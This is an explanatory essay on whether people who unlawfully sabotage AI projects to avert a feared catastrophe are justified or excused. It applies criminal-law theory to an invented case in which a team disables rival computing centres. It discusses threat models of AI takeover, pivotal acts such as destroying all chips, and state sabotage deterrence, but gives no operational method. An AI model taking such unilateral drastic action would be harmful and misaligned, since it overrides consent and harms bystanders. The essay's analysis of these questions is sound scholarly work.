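# Justification, excuse and accountability after emergency action against AI

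## Emergency action against AI and the questions it leaves behind

Emergency action against AI is action taken without legal authority to stop an AI project that the actor believes will cause a catastrophe. The feared catastrophe is usually that people lose control of systems far more capable than themselves and, in the worst case, that everyone dies. An emergency actor is any person, company or state that acts in this way. The term includes actors who turn out to be mistaken, because they need only believe in the danger. It excludes regulators and police acting within their powers.

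Emergency action against AI raises an old problem in criminal law and political philosophy. If someone averts a disaster by breaking the law and harming people who never agreed to the harm, may a court still try that person, and should the person want a trial? People rarely ask this in small cases. A passer-by who breaks a window to pull a child from a burning house will not face charges, and the householder would gladly have given up the window. With AI, experts disagree about whether there is any danger, and the damage may fall on thousands of strangers. If the act succeeds, the catastrophe never happens, so people see only the damage.

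### From a locked door to a strike on a computing centre

Protests are at the mild end of emergency action against AI. Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail in August 2026 after locking the doors of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT (IBTimes UK, *Regain Your Humanity*, 2026). Her sentence was 14 days (Al Bawaba, *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69*, 2026). In the same month, 13 students occupied OpenAI's office in Washington. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that the occupation lasted two hours. Such protests take up some of a company's time and do almost no harm to anyone else.

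Violence against people raises separate questions. In April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to the federal complaint, he then told guards at the company's headquarters that he meant to burn the building and kill anyone inside. Investigators recovered writings in which he warned that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction.

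Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that AI could cause human extinction, thinks that unlawful violence could not prevent it. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he argued that AI research has no single point whose loss would stop it. If one company collapsed, its competitors would buy its chips. If one researcher disappeared, someone else would make a different advance a few months later. Shutting down 5% of the research would not save 5% of the people; everyone would die slightly later. He wants a treaty that gathers the specialised chips behind large AI systems into a limited number of centres under international supervision. He accepts that states might have to enforce it by destroying a centre that defied the ban. He argues that people can avoid this kind of force because it comes from a few known sources under rules they can learn, whereas they cannot plan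 around violence by strangers.

The argument from futility is strong against an attack on one person or one firm. It is weaker against an act that would stop every dangerous project at once, which writers on AI risk have discussed under the name "pivotal act". The phrase originally covered anything that would make a large positive difference a billion years later, including peaceful achievements. Yudkowsky used it more narrowly in 2022. He argued that whoever first controls a powerful AI must use it for a task large enough to stop others from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example was destroying all the chips that such systems run on. He said he did not advocate this and meant it only as a rough measure of the power required. He also held that no act weak enough to be safe would be enough. In this narrower sense, a pivotal act is something a single actor does that changes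 the world enough to end the period of greatest danger from AI.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has argued against planning for such acts, worries mainly that a single actor would carry them out. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he proposed that many people and institutions could bring about the same change of course through many separate acts. He granted that this would take more coordination but thought it would involve less extreme risk-taking. Critch agrees that humanity should have some means of shutting down runaway AI in an emergency, but he objects to AI companies planning to build and use it. A company with such plans gives its rivals a reason to hurry and to fear for their own safety.

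States already have means that no company can match. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues describe a standoff in which each great power holds back from destabilising AI projects because it expects its rivals to sabotage them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They deny that they are calling for attacks, and they contrast this deterrence with a pivotal act by a lone and perhaps private actor. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar scenario and explains why it is fragile. Security at the leading projects would have to be good enough to keep the technology from private groups, yet poor enough for foreign states to see inside and interfere. A threat harms nobody directly unless it is carried out, but a state that does strike becomes an emergency actor in the full sense,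 at least towards the people abroad over whom it has no authority.

Iran attacked computing centres in March 2026 for reasons of war, not from fear of AI, but the episode is the best evidence so far of who is harmed when a computing centre stops, including many people who have never thought about the building. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported that Iranian drones or missiles hit two centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. All three belonged to Amazon's cloud business, which rents computing power to other organisations. Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region. An Iranian news agency said that the Bahrain centre was a target because it supported the enemy's military. The American military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, but Kahn found no public evidence on whether the strikes had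 disrupted any of it. Amazon's centres in the two countries were still offline in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

### What it means to override consent

Overriding consent means imposing serious harm or risk on people who have not agreed to it, either directly or through their institutions. A patient who signs for an operation agrees directly. Citizens agree through institutions when a legislature they can vote out passes a law, and on most accounts of democracy this includes those who voted for the other side. Someone who takes emergency action has neither kind of agreement. Locking employees out of their office, so that they lose a morning's work, barely counts as serious, if at all. Leaving a bank customer unable to pay for food comes closer, and a death caused by a failed service clearly counts.

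Emergency actors can reply that the AI companies were the first to act without consent, because a company that runs some risk of killing everyone has not asked everyone's permission. Yudkowsky's way of sorting dangerous products supports this complaint. If a product endangers only customers who understand the risk, he would by default leave the decision to them and the company. If it endangers bystanders, cities and countries can make different rules and people can choose where to live. If it kills people on the other side of the planet, he thinks it requires international agreement, and he puts superintelligent AI in this group.

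If Yudkowsky is right about the danger, the developers are overriding consent on a scale that no saboteur could match. This may well weaken their standing to complain when someone stops them, but it doesn't weaken the standing of third parties. A person who dies in an outage agreed to neither the dangerous project nor the sabotage, and the developers' wrong is no reason for that person to bear the harm of stopping the project. Yudkowsky's sorting also leaves the decision to treaty-makers, not to whoever is able to act first.

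A treaty can authorise force that affects people who never consented to it. Yudkowsky imagines North Korea building an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips, and he would have the treaty powers warn it and then, if diplomacy failed, destroy the centre with conventional weapons. The states that signed would have agreed to this, but North Koreans would not have, and neither would anyone downwind of a war that followed. This lawful force has a much better claim to authority than a saboteur's, because it follows public rules and gives warning, but it would still override the consent of some of the people it affected. Whether an action is authorised is therefore a separate question from whether it respects consent.

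### Four questions

People arguing about emergency action often treat four questions as one: whether the act was right, whether the actor is to blame, whether the actor must answer for it, and whether the actor deserves punishment.

Criminal lawyers distinguish between justification, the defence that a normally forbidden act was right or permissible in the circumstances, and excuse, the defence that the act was wrong but the actor should be spared some or all of the blame. People who take emergency action against AI will most naturally plead necessity, the claim that breaking a rule was the only way to avert a greater harm. Legal systems differ on whether necessity is a justification or an excuse.

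Answerability is the duty to explain one's act to those entitled to ask, and it can exist even when the act deserves no condemnation. A police officer who fires at an armed attacker may have acted rightly, but most people would still expect an inquiry that includes the officer's account. Nobody takes the inquiry to imply guilt, but the officer cannot avoid it by declaring the shooting justified. For action against AI, much of the difficulty is deciding who is entitled to ask. The company whose project was stopped has some claim to an explanation, the families of the dead surely have a stronger one, and both may live in countries whose courts have no power over the actor.

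Whether to punish someone is a separate question from whether they are to blame or should have to account for what they did. A driver whose carelessness kills his own child is to blame and may have to answer for it in court, yet many people would see no point in sending him to prison. Someone might also favour punishing a person who did the right thing, for instance because letting them off would encourage others with worse judgment, but this could be unfair to the person even if it worked.

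Whether a person may face trial after a successful emergency action is mainly a question of answerability. People find the question harsher than it is when they take it to be about punishment, and they underestimate its difficulty when they assume that a right act needs no explanation.

### The shutdown case

Real incidents rarely keep the four questions apart, because the facts are in dispute. An invented case can fix them.

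A team inside one AI company comes to believe that a rival's training run, the long computation that produces a new AI system, will end in catastrophe. No government, court or treaty body has authorised the team to act. The team disables the computing centres of three rival companies for six months, which stops the run. Services that relied on those centres fail, causing 40 deaths and $30 billion in economic losses. The case does not specify how the team disabled the centres, because the method does not affect any of the four questions.

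The harm in these figures is too large to dismiss, but very small compared with what the team feared. The shutdown also falls short of a pivotal act, because it stops one training run and gains six months without ending the period of danger.

There are four variants. The deaths, the losses and the absence of authority are the same in all of them.

| Variant | Was the danger real? | Would something milder have worked? | Why did the team act? |
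|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | To avert the catastrophe |
| B | Yes | Yes, but the team was terrified and overlooked it | To avert the catastrophe |
| C | No, though the evidence for it was good | There was nothing to avert | To avert the catastrophe |
| D | Yes | No | To gain power |

Variant A assumes that the team's act works, which Yudkowsky doubts of attacks by lone individuals. Someone who shares his doubts will think A very unlikely, but it is useful because it is the most favourable scenario for an emergency actor. If the team in A still has to answer to the families of the 40, then every team with a weaker case also has to answer to those it harms.

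D has the same results as A, including the same deaths, so anyone who judges acts only by their results must call both right or neither. Someone who thinks a person's reasons also affect whether an act was right can judge the two cases differently, but must then explain how outsiders could learn those reasons. In both cases the team works for a competitor that gains six months on three rivals, whatever the team's motives. The honest team in A therefore benefits just as the ambitious team in D does, and both will give the same account afterwards.

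In B, the 40 deaths were avoidable. A calmer team would have seen a milder way to remove the danger, so the claim that there was no other way is false. The team's fear may still reduce its blame. How much it should do so depends partly on details the case leaves open, such as whether the team had weeks or hours to think, and whether it had cut itself off from colleagues who might have pointed out the alternative.

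C is the hardest to classify. The team was careful, its evidence was good, and a reasonable person with the same evidence would also have believed there was a danger. But there was none, and 40 people died for nothing. The team may have acted rightly and had terrible luck, or it may have acted wrongly but not deserve blame. Theorists of criminal law disagree about which description is correct, and the answer affects what the team can say to the families.

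## What separates a justification from an excuse

In *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin started from how people justify and excuse themselves in everyday speech. Someone who offers a justification takes responsibility for what he did, while someone who offers an excuse argues that it isn't quite fair to say simply that he did it, because somebody nudged him or his hand slipped. In Austin's example, dropping a tea-tray is justified if the crash headed off a quarrel that was about to break out, but only excusable if there was a wasp.

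In the shutdown case, the team in variant A can offer a justification. The team in variant B was so frightened that it overlooked a milder alternative, so it can offer only an excuse. Austin warned that an excuse seldom clears anyone completely. If I break your dish, my best defence may be that I am clumsy, which is itself a criticism. Similarly, to explain why it overlooked the alternative, the team in B has to admit that it panicked when other people's lives depended on its judgment.

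### The standard account and its rivals

George Fletcher, an American theorist of criminal law, gave the distinction its standard legal form in *Rethinking Criminal Law* (1978). His encyclopedia entry *Justification* sets out the order in which a court should consider the two defences. The court first asks whether the accused broke a rule of the criminal law, then whether breaking it was unjustified, and then whether the accused is personally to blame. A "no" at any step ends the case, so the court considers an excuse only after a justification has failed.

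Fletcher also thinks the two defences have different audiences. According to his companion entry, *Excuse*, justifications are exceptions to the law's prohibitions that anyone may read and act on. Excuses are directed at judges and juries, who decide whom to blame. Excusing someone doesn't change the prohibition, so a person who was excused and then did the same thing again would be guilty.

The American legal theorist Mitchell Berman starts from a similar contrast between rules for the public and rules for courts, and he concludes that the legal distinction between justification and excuse has nothing to do with morality. In *Justification and Excuse, Law and Morality* (2003), he holds that a justified action is not a crime, while an excused defendant has committed a crime but is not punishable. A legislature can permit what is morally wrong and forbid what is morally right. On this definition,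 the team in A could be right by every moral standard and still have no legal justification, because the law contained no exception that covered it.

Theorists also disagree about whether a person must be right about the facts to be justified. Marcia Baron (2005), in *Justifications and Excuses*, argues that a reasonable belief is enough. She says we need this concept even if we stop using the word "justified" for it, and that it is not just an excuse under another name. In variant C, where the danger was unreal but the evidence for it was good, she would allow that the team was justified. Fletcher would presumably allow only an excuse, since he denies that a belief can by itself create a right to injure an innocent person. They differ because people want to use "justified" to judge both how well the team reasoned and whether the 40 people should have died, and in C those judgments conflict.

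In his early work, the legal philosopher John Gardner held that an act was justified if there was in fact an undefeated reason for it and the person acted for that reason. A reason is undefeated if the reasons against the act do not outweigh it. Edwards (2025) points out in *Justification as Excuse Plus* that Gardner later added a further condition, that the person would still have had an excuse if the reason had turned out to be defeated. Suppose that a dream convinced the team of the danger, and the danger happened to be real. The team would pass Gardner's early test but fail his later one, because nobody would excuse a shutdown based on a dream if the danger had been unreal.

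Gardner and Fletcher also mean different things by an excuse. For Fletcher, the central case is a person under so much pressure that the act hardly seems his own choice. Gardner thought an excused person had acted on justified beliefs or emotions, even though the act itself was not justified. Edwards finds this slightly too strict. He thinks a person should also be excused for acting on an unjustified belief if they were not at fault for holding it.

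Given this disagreement, it is understandable that Andrew Botterell (2008), in *A Primer on the Distinction between Justification and Excuse*, considers the distinction important but doubts that anyone can draw it firmly. *Excuse, justification and collapse* (2024) gives one reason for doubt. Suppose a gangster threatens to slash your face unless you lie in court, and you lie. The law might forbid the lie but excuse you. It could instead permit a narrower act, lying in court under a credible threat that many people would not resist, and then you would be justified. It seems that any excuse could be turned into a justification this way. For example, a lawyer for the team in B could ask the court to permit "disabling computing centres in reasonable terror".

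The paper argues that in criminal law, though not necessarily in morality generally, legislatures have to weigh things that individuals do not. A legislature deciding whether to permit shutdowns must consider everyone who will read the rule, including people whose terror has no basis. It can therefore refuse permission while accepting that few people in the team's position would have done better.

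### Who may help, and who may fight back

If I may defend myself against an attacker, a stranger who knows the facts may defend me too. Fletcher thinks this is true of justifications in general. An excuse applies to the person under pressure, although German law extends some excuses to people who act to protect relatives or others close to them. In variant A, an outside engineer who knew the facts could help the team without doing anything wrong. In variant B, the team's fear would not excuse her. If she was calm enough to see the milder alternative and joined them anyway, she helped kill 40 people needlessly.

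The right to fight back also depends on whether the other person's force is justified or excused. Fletcher notes that a person may not use force in self-defence against a police officer making a valid arrest, because the officer's force is justified, but may use it against an insane attacker, whose attack is unlawful even though it is excused. On this rule, a security guard at one of the rival companies may fight the team in B but not in A.

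The rule is hard to apply in A because the guard doesn't know which variant he is in. As far as he can tell, the team could be mistaken, hungry for power or simply criminal. Kent Greenawalt, an American legal scholar, used cases of this kind against the standard account in *The Perplexing Borders of Justification and Excuse* (1984). Hurd (1999) describes them in *Justification and Excuse, Wrongdoing and Culpability* before arguing against him. In one, a woman reasonably believes that the man circling her house has come to kill her, and she shoots at him. He is actually there to read the meter, and he shoots back. Greenawalt thought that both were justified because both had good reasons for what they did. Fletcher holds that two sides in a conflict can never both be justified, so he would say that the woman has only an excuse. By the same reasoning, so does the guard who fights the team in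 A.

Hurd agrees with Fletcher that the two sides cannot both be justified. She argues that if a prison guard knew a prisoner was escaping only to save his life and meant to give himself up afterwards, the guard would be wrong to stop him, unless the guard's job gave him a duty to stop every escape. A company's security guard could claim a similar duty, but less convincingly, since he protects an employer's property and a prison guard protects the public.

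In B, the guard's right to resist is awkward because the danger is real. If he drives the team away and nobody takes the milder step, the catastrophe happens. A guard who knew all the facts would have to make sure someone took that step, and it is doubtful that he should stop the team before someone did.

Greenawalt has another example that fits variant A. John attacks Mike with a knife, and Mike draws his own knife to defend himself. Arnold, who is much stronger than both, can grab them by the wrist and make them drop their knives. Mike is justified in defending himself, and Arnold is justified in stopping him. Suppose a government learned of the training run and the team's plan just in time to stop both. It could surely stop the team, even if the team had been right to act when it saw nobody else who would.

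Fletcher's rule is hardest to accept when it is applied to people whom the shutdown will kill. A patient in variant A might learn that the shutdown will cut off a service that keeps her alive, and have a chance to stop the team. Unlike a man who submits to a lawful arrest, she could not argue her case in court the next day, because she would be dead. Fletcher could say that resisting would be wrong but excusable, and German law does excuse some people who kill to save themselves. Many people would go further and say that she does no wrong by defending her life, even if the team does no wrong by acting. Anyone who says this has to accept that both sides in a conflict can be justified after all.

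### Whether the act sets an example

Paul Robinson, who wrote a standard treatise on criminal law defences, defines justified conduct as conduct that society should encourage, or at least tolerate, in similar circumstances in future. Excused conduct is conduct that people should avoid even in the same situation. A court that justified the team in A would be telling other teams that they may do the same in the same circumstances. But a team can act only on what it believes its circumstances to be, and a team in C believes that it is in A, so it would feel just as free to act.

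Greenawalt did not mind if people copied reasonable mistakes, at least in some cases. A man sees two strangers beating a teenage boy and goes to the boy's rescue, and the strangers turn out to be plain-clothes police officers making a lawful arrest. Greenawalt thought the rescuer deserved praise and that people should wish others to act as he did. But Greenawalt was writing about situations that call for an instant judgment. Someone who stops to investigate a beating may arrive too late to help. A team with weeks to check its evidence can ask outsiders to look for errors. If it doesn't, there is much less reason to want others to follow its example.

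### Whether an apology is due

An excuse and an apology usually go together. In another of Austin's examples, I shoot your donkey when I meant to shoot mine, and I come to your door to say I'm sorry. My explanation may stop you from blaming me, but it would be very strange to give it without apologising. The team in B owes the families an apology whichever account is correct.

Whether the team in A has anything to apologise for depends on whether a justification admits a wrong. Gardner's *In Defence of Defences* contrasts two positions that lawyers tend to switch between. On the first, an act is wrong only if it is wrong all things considered, so a justified person has done no wrong and presumably has nothing to apologise for. On the second, pleading a justification means admitting a wrong and then defending it. Fletcher leans towards the second position. He observes that killing a fly needs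 no justification, whereas killing an attacker in self-defence leaves us with regret that a human being has died. But regret is not an apology, and the attacker, unlike the 40 people, had brought the danger on himself. Calling the team's act justified does not settle what they owe the families of the 40, a question philosophers discuss under the name of moral remainder.

### The right deed for a bad reason

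The team in variant D does the same thing as the team in A, but to gain power. Robinson and Hurd judge the deed. For Hurd, an act is justified if the best moral theory permits it, whatever the actor believed. She argues that morality forbids killing and stealing but not thoughts about them. Such thoughts bear on a person's culpability, which she treats as separate from wrongdoing. On her view, the shutdown in D is as justified as the shutdown in A.

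Fletcher also looks at the actor's reasons. He imagines a patient who hits his doctor, perhaps in anger about the bill, without knowing that the doctor is about to murder him by injecting air into his veins. If the patient had known, he could have claimed self-defence. For Fletcher, a justification is a good reason for breaking a rule, and a person cannot act on a reason he doesn't know about.

Gardner made a similar point in *Justifications and Reasons*. He distinguished guiding reasons, which bear on what someone ought to do, from explanatory reasons, which are why the person did it. He thought an act was justified only if the same reason was both. In D, averting the catastrophe was a good guiding reason, but the team acted out of a desire for power.

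Edwards gives a more extreme example. A man commits murder to get an inheritance and unknowingly saves many lives, because his victim was about to set off explosives. Edwards builds on an argument by the legal theorist Andrew Simester that criminal courts should grant a justification only to people who are not at fault. Whether people are at fault depends on how they reasoned, and the lucky outcome doesn't change how the murderer reasoned.

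The angry patient and the murderer are easier cases than D, because neither knew the facts that would have justified him. Robinson would convict such people of an attempted crime, since they set out to do something unlawful and did something permissible by luck. The team in D, by contrast, knew about the danger and knew that the shutdown would remove it.

Even Hurd's account of culpability does not clearly apply to this team. She defines culpability as intending to commit a wrongful act, knowing that one will, or failing to see from the available evidence that one will. If the shutdown was right, the team did not intend a wrongful act in carrying it out. To find the team culpable, Hurd would have to look at what it meant to do with its power afterwards.

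I don't expect one answer to serve both the guard and the judge, and each side of this dispute is right about one of them. A guard who knows the facts needs to know what will happen if he stops the team. The team's motives make no difference to that, because stopping the team in D leads to the same catastrophe as stopping the team in A. A judge deciding whether the team deserves an acquittal should care a great deal about its motives. Nobody should have prevented the shutdown in D, but the team that carried it out has a poor claim to be treated like the team in A.

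### Insanity and mitigation

Gardner treats insanity as a denial of responsibility, separate from both justification and excuse. In *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law*, he imagines asking someone, "Why did you hit him?" A person who says that he had to protect himself offers a justification. A person who says that he finally lost his temper after an afternoon of taunts offers an excuse. But someone who says that a new medicine left him with no idea what he was doing denies that he was responsible for his actions. Fletcher treats insanity as the model excuse, but Gardner keeps it separate because people who make excuses claim to have reacted reasonably, which people who plead insanity do not claim.

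Gardner thought defendants care about this difference. A woman who has killed an abusive husband may prefer to say that he provoked her, even if a plea of mental illness would be more likely to succeed, because she wants the court to judge her as a reasonable person. Emergency actors have a further reason to avoid pleading insanity, because it would discredit the warning about AI that led them to act.

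Mitigation is a reason for a lighter punishment after a conviction. A court must either convict or acquit, but it can punish more or less severely, and courts accept a much wider range of considerations when sentencing than as defences. Austin noticed that mitigation falls between partial justification and partial excuse. If a court convicted the team in B, the team's lawyers could argue in mitigation both that it had averted a catastrophe and that it had acted in terror.

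### Why a planned act is hard to excuse

Most excuses suit people overwhelmed by events, such as a starving man who steals food or a driver who helps with a crime because a gunman has threatened to kill him. On Fletcher's account, the court asks whether the person could fairly have been expected to resist the pressure. The danger has to be imminent, because a distant danger leaves room for choice. The person must also not be responsible for the pressure, so a hunger striker who steals food cannot plead starvation. If a person broke the law expecting to be excused, that is a good argument against excusing them.

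Fletcher adds that people who step in to help strangers are usually thought to do so freely, which would rule out an excuse. This is less of a problem for the shutdown team, because its members and their families would also die in the catastrophe. The other conditions are harder to meet. Disabling the computing centres of three companies takes planning, and people who hold meetings, divide up the work and wait for the right moment will struggle to show that fear deprived them of a choice. Asking a lawyer beforehand whether a jury would sympathise would further weaken their case for an excuse.

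Gardner's account is more favourable to people who stay calm, because they can have an excuse if their beliefs were reasonable. Fletcher also excuses reasonable mistakes in self-defence, so the team in C may have an excuse on either account, even if it planned carefully. But excuses of this kind require people to have taken care. In *The Gist of Excuses*, Gardner observed that criminal law often judges actions by standards of character, such as carefulness and self-discipline. If the team in B had weeks to think and never looked for a milder alternative, it would have trouble meeting those standards. A calm team that knew all the facts but gave too little weight to 40 lives would have no excuse under either theory, because it would have made no factual mistake and faced no overwhelming pressure.

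Many emergency actors will therefore have a justification or no defence at all. But even a successful plea of necessity may not be a justification. Gardner gives the example of a fire engine that drives through a red light on its way to a fire and causes a serious accident. One legal system might treat the driver as having acted rightly in an emergency, and another as having done something wrong but understandable under pressure.

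### Whether courts need the distinction

Greenawalt thought the law should stop trying to separate the two defences systematically. He would call an act justified if it was "warranted", meaning the person had good reasons for it at the time, and excused if it was unwarranted but the person was not to blame. He admitted that this was imprecise, but argued that more precision would require distinctions the concepts cannot support and would make juries' work harder.

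The American law professor Gabriel Chin went further, arguing in *Unjustified* (2009) that the distinction has no practical use in criminal courts. Either kind of complete defence ends the prosecution. The public cannot infer from an acquittal that the defendant behaved well, because a jury must also acquit if it has a reasonable doubt. Applying the distinction could also require jurors to decide things that nobody can know. If a householder kills a suspected arsonist who is reaching for a match, jurors would have to decide what the dead man was going to do with it. A jury in the shutdown case would have a harder task, because to tell A from C it would have to decide what an AI system would have done if its developers had finished training it.

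Edwards reaches a similar conclusion about convictions, although he takes the theory much more seriously. If a justification requires everything an excuse does plus a good reason, as Gardner came to believe, a court can acquit once it finds the conditions for an excuse, without having to ask whether the good reason existed. The team in C would go free on the same basis as the team in A, and the team in D would go to prison despite having averted a catastrophe.

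Donald Horowitz, replying to Greenawalt in 1986, argued that justification and excuse have separate roles and that the law should not blur them. He thought that criminal law exists to foster morality and discourage crime, so people considering a crime need to understand what would make their act lawful. Joshua Dressler argues similarly, in the *Justification versus Excuse* section of his criminal law textbook, that people should choose justifiable actions over wrongful but excusable ones, and that the law gives them too little guidance if it does not label the two clearly.

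Chin has the stronger argument about jury verdicts. A jury gives no reasons for finding someone not guilty, so nobody can learn from the verdict whether the team was right. But statutes and appeal judgments do give reasons, and people who plan a shutdown for weeks have time to read them, while a man who rushes to rescue a boy in the street will not look up the law first. Horowitz's point is therefore stronger for emergency action against AI than for most of the examples in this literature. If a court acquitted the team in B and called its act justified, the next team would have less reason to look for a milder alternative.

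Whether an act is justified or excused matters less for people who help. Chin notes that modern codes judge helpers by their own conduct and state of mind. An engineer who reasonably believed that she was helping with a lawful act should not face punishment just because the team turned out to be acting unlawfully. One who believed that she was helping criminals may be guilty of an attempt even if the team was justified. Whether the team was in fact justified matters mainly for the few helpers who know all the facts.

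Resistance is similar, because a court would have to judge the guard by what he could reasonably believe when the team arrived. The difference between A and B would affect his rights only if he knew which case he was in. It could matter more to a government that had time to examine the evidence before deciding whether to stop the team, although a government might also be able to stop the training run itself.

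## How courts and codes classify necessity

Where American law allows a necessity defence, it usually treats it as a justification. Canadian law treats necessity as an excuse, and German law has one defence of each kind. In 1884 English judges refused to accept necessity as a defence to murder and left it to the Crown to spare the killers. Each system's reasons affect what a defendant must prove and whether anyone can rely on the defence before acting.

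### Choosing the lesser evil in American law

The best-known version of necessity as a justification is section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, on the "choice of evils". The American Law Institute, an association of judges and lawyers, published the code in 1962 as a set of model criminal laws for states to adopt. The encyclopedia entry *Justification* quotes the section's main conditions.

The defendant must have believed that the conduct was necessary to avoid an evil to himself or to someone else, even a stranger. At this stage, the belief need not be true or even reasonable. The section sets no limit on how far off the evil may be.

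The evil avoided must also be greater than the evil that the broken law exists to prevent. Dressler's textbook, *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022), explains that the judge or jury makes this comparison, although the Code does not specify which. The defendant's own opinion does not count, so someone who sincerely thinks that a forest is worth more than a forester's life cannot rely on that belief to meet the requirement. The section does not rule out killing. The Code's drafters gave the example of a person who breaches a dike, knowing that the water will drown the people on one farm, because there is no other way to save a town.

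Two more conditions stop courts from overruling the legislature. If the law already has an exception or defence for the specific situation, that rule applies and section 3.02 does not. The defence also fails if the legislature plainly meant to exclude it, which is one reason protesters who plead necessity usually lose.

The section ends with a rule about carelessness, which also appears in the Maine Legislature's *Competing Harms*. A person who was reckless or negligent in bringing about the dilemma, or in judging that the act was necessary, loses the justification for any crime that requires only recklessness or negligence. Someone who carelessly concludes that he has to kill may therefore escape a conviction for intentional murder but still be guilty of manslaughter or negligent homicide.

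Under the Code, courts thus judge defendants on the facts as the defendants believed them to be, but by the community's values. In variant C, where the danger was not real but the evidence for it was good, the team would have a justification, and Baron agrees that it should.

Hoffheimer found in *Codifying Necessity* that the US federal government and most states have refused to enact a general necessity defence, and that the states with one restrict it heavily. Courts sometimes allow the defence without a statute. The Hawaii Legislature's *Choice of evils* follows the Code closely but requires the harm being avoided to be imminent. Delaware's statute, also titled *Justification*, requires an injury that is about to occur through no fault of the defendant. The need to avoid that injury must clearly outweigh the harm done, by ordinary standards of intelligence and morality. A Delaware defendant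 must also show that the act was necessary, whereas the Code requires only that the defendant believed it was.

### The smugglers' excuse in Canada

The leading Canadian case is the Supreme Court's *R. v. Perka, Nelson, Hines and Johnson* (1984). According to a summary of the decision, a ship carrying marijuana from Colombia to Alaska developed mechanical trouble in bad weather and ran aground while seeking shelter on the Canadian coast. The captain feared that it would capsize and ordered the crew to unload the cargo. The smugglers, charged with importing marijuana into Canada and possessing it for trafficking, pleaded necessity because they had never planned to bring it into the country.

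Brian Dickson, writing for the majority, held that necessity could only be an excuse. He did not want courts to say that people may break the law whenever they think some other value is higher. But he accepted that it is unjust to punish someone who had no other reasonable choice. His example was a lost climber who breaks into a mountain cabin to avoid freezing to death. The climber can control his movements, but in Dickson's terms his act is "morally involuntary". *Self-Defence, Necessity, and Duress*, a chapter on Canadian criminal law, explains that on this view the emergency, not the accused, is to blame for the crime.

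The judgment set three limits, according to Alexi, a legal research company. The peril must be clear and imminent, there must be no reasonable legal way out, and the harm done must be less than the harm avoided. The Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not properly told the jury to consider whether the smugglers had a legal way out.

Bertha Wilson, another of the judges, would have allowed necessity as a justification in limited cases. According to a summary of *Perka v The Queen*, she thought it could justify an act only if the accused was carrying out a duty that the law recognises, and was right to put it ahead of the duty he broke. She wanted to keep legal duties separate from what is charitable or good. The shutdown team would fail her test even in variant A, because no law gave it a duty to stop a rival's training run.

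*Necessity as a Justification*, a critique of the judgment, accepts the distinction between the two kinds of defence but argues that treating necessity only as an excuse would lead to fictions and casuistry. The captain, for example, weighed a cargo against his ship and made a sensible decision, so it is artificial to acquit him on the ground that he hardly had a choice. The requirement of proportion is also easier to explain if people in emergencies do choose. In *Emotions and the Veil of Voluntarism*, Berger similarly criticises a later Canadian case on duress, arguing that when judges call an act involuntary, they avoid the moral question of whether the accused deserves blame.

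These criticisms are persuasive when applied to people who act calmly and well. But Dickson's worry about people who choose their own higher values is still serious, and emergency action against AI is a good example of what he feared.

### Two defences in the German code

The *German Criminal Code* treats necessity as a justification in one section and as an excuse in the next. Both sections require a present danger that the person could not otherwise avert.

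Section 34, the justification, covers danger to any legal interest, including property and honour, and protects people who act for strangers. The court weighs the conflicting interests and the degree of danger to each, and the interest saved must substantially outweigh the one harmed. The act must also be an adequate means of averting the danger. If it meets these conditions, the act is not unlawful.

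Section 35 provides an excuse, but only for someone who acts to save himself, a relative or someone close to him from danger to life, limb or liberty. The act remains unlawful, but he acts "without guilt", and the court does not have to find that he saved more than he destroyed. He loses the excuse if it was fair to expect him to accept the danger, for instance because he had caused it. If he wrongly believed in circumstances that would have excused him, the court may punish him only if he could have avoided the mistake, and must then reduce the penalty.

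The code treats helpers and people who resist in much the same way as Fletcher's theory does. Section 27 punishes only those who help with an unlawful act, and section 32 permits self-defence only against an unlawful attack. An act is lawful for both purposes if section 34 covers it, but unlawful if only section 35 does.

The *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937) also treats necessity as either a justification or an excuse. Under the excuse, the court reduces the penalty if the person could reasonably have been expected to give up what was in danger. If not, the person has committed no offence.

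### A killing at sea

The most famous case on necessity, *Regina v. Dudley and Stephens*, is about three men who ate a boy. The jury found that on 5 July 1884 a storm forced the crew of an English yacht into an open boat 1,600 miles from the Cape of Good Hope. Thomas Dudley, Edwin Stephens, a man named Brooks and the boy, Richard Parker, who was 17 or 18, had two tins of turnips and no water except the rain they could catch in their oilskin capes. They caught a small turtle on the fourth day and finished it on the twelfth, after which they had nothing to eat.

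On the eighteenth day Dudley and Stephens suggested to Brooks that someone should die to save the rest. Brooks disagreed, and nobody asked Parker, the boy. Dudley later proposed drawing lots, but Brooks refused, and again nobody asked Parker. On 25 July, with no ship in sight, Dudley told Brooks to go and sleep. Parker was lying in the bottom of the boat, helpless from hunger and from drinking seawater. Dudley prayed for forgiveness for them all. Then, with Stephens's agreement, he told Parker that his time had come and cut his throat. All three men ate the body. A passing ship rescued them four days later.

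The jury found that the men would probably have died within those four days if they had not eaten Parker, and that he would probably have died before them. It also found that there was no greater need to kill the boy than one of the men. It did not know whether the killing was murder and left the question to the judges.

In *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, five judges of the England and Wales High Court unanimously held that killing Parker was murder. Lord Coleridge, the Lord Chief Justice, gave the judgment. The older authorities allowed a person to kill an attacker in self-defence, but Parker had attacked nobody. Coleridge denied that people have an absolute need to stay alive, since soldiers and ships' captains sometimes have a duty to die. He asked who could judge this kind of necessity, and whether strength or intellect should measure the value of a life. If the law allowed the plea,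 the person who stood to gain from the killing would decide whether it was necessary. Another judge, Grove, added that if killing Parker was justified, two of the survivors could next have justifiably killed the third, and then the stronger could have killed the weaker.

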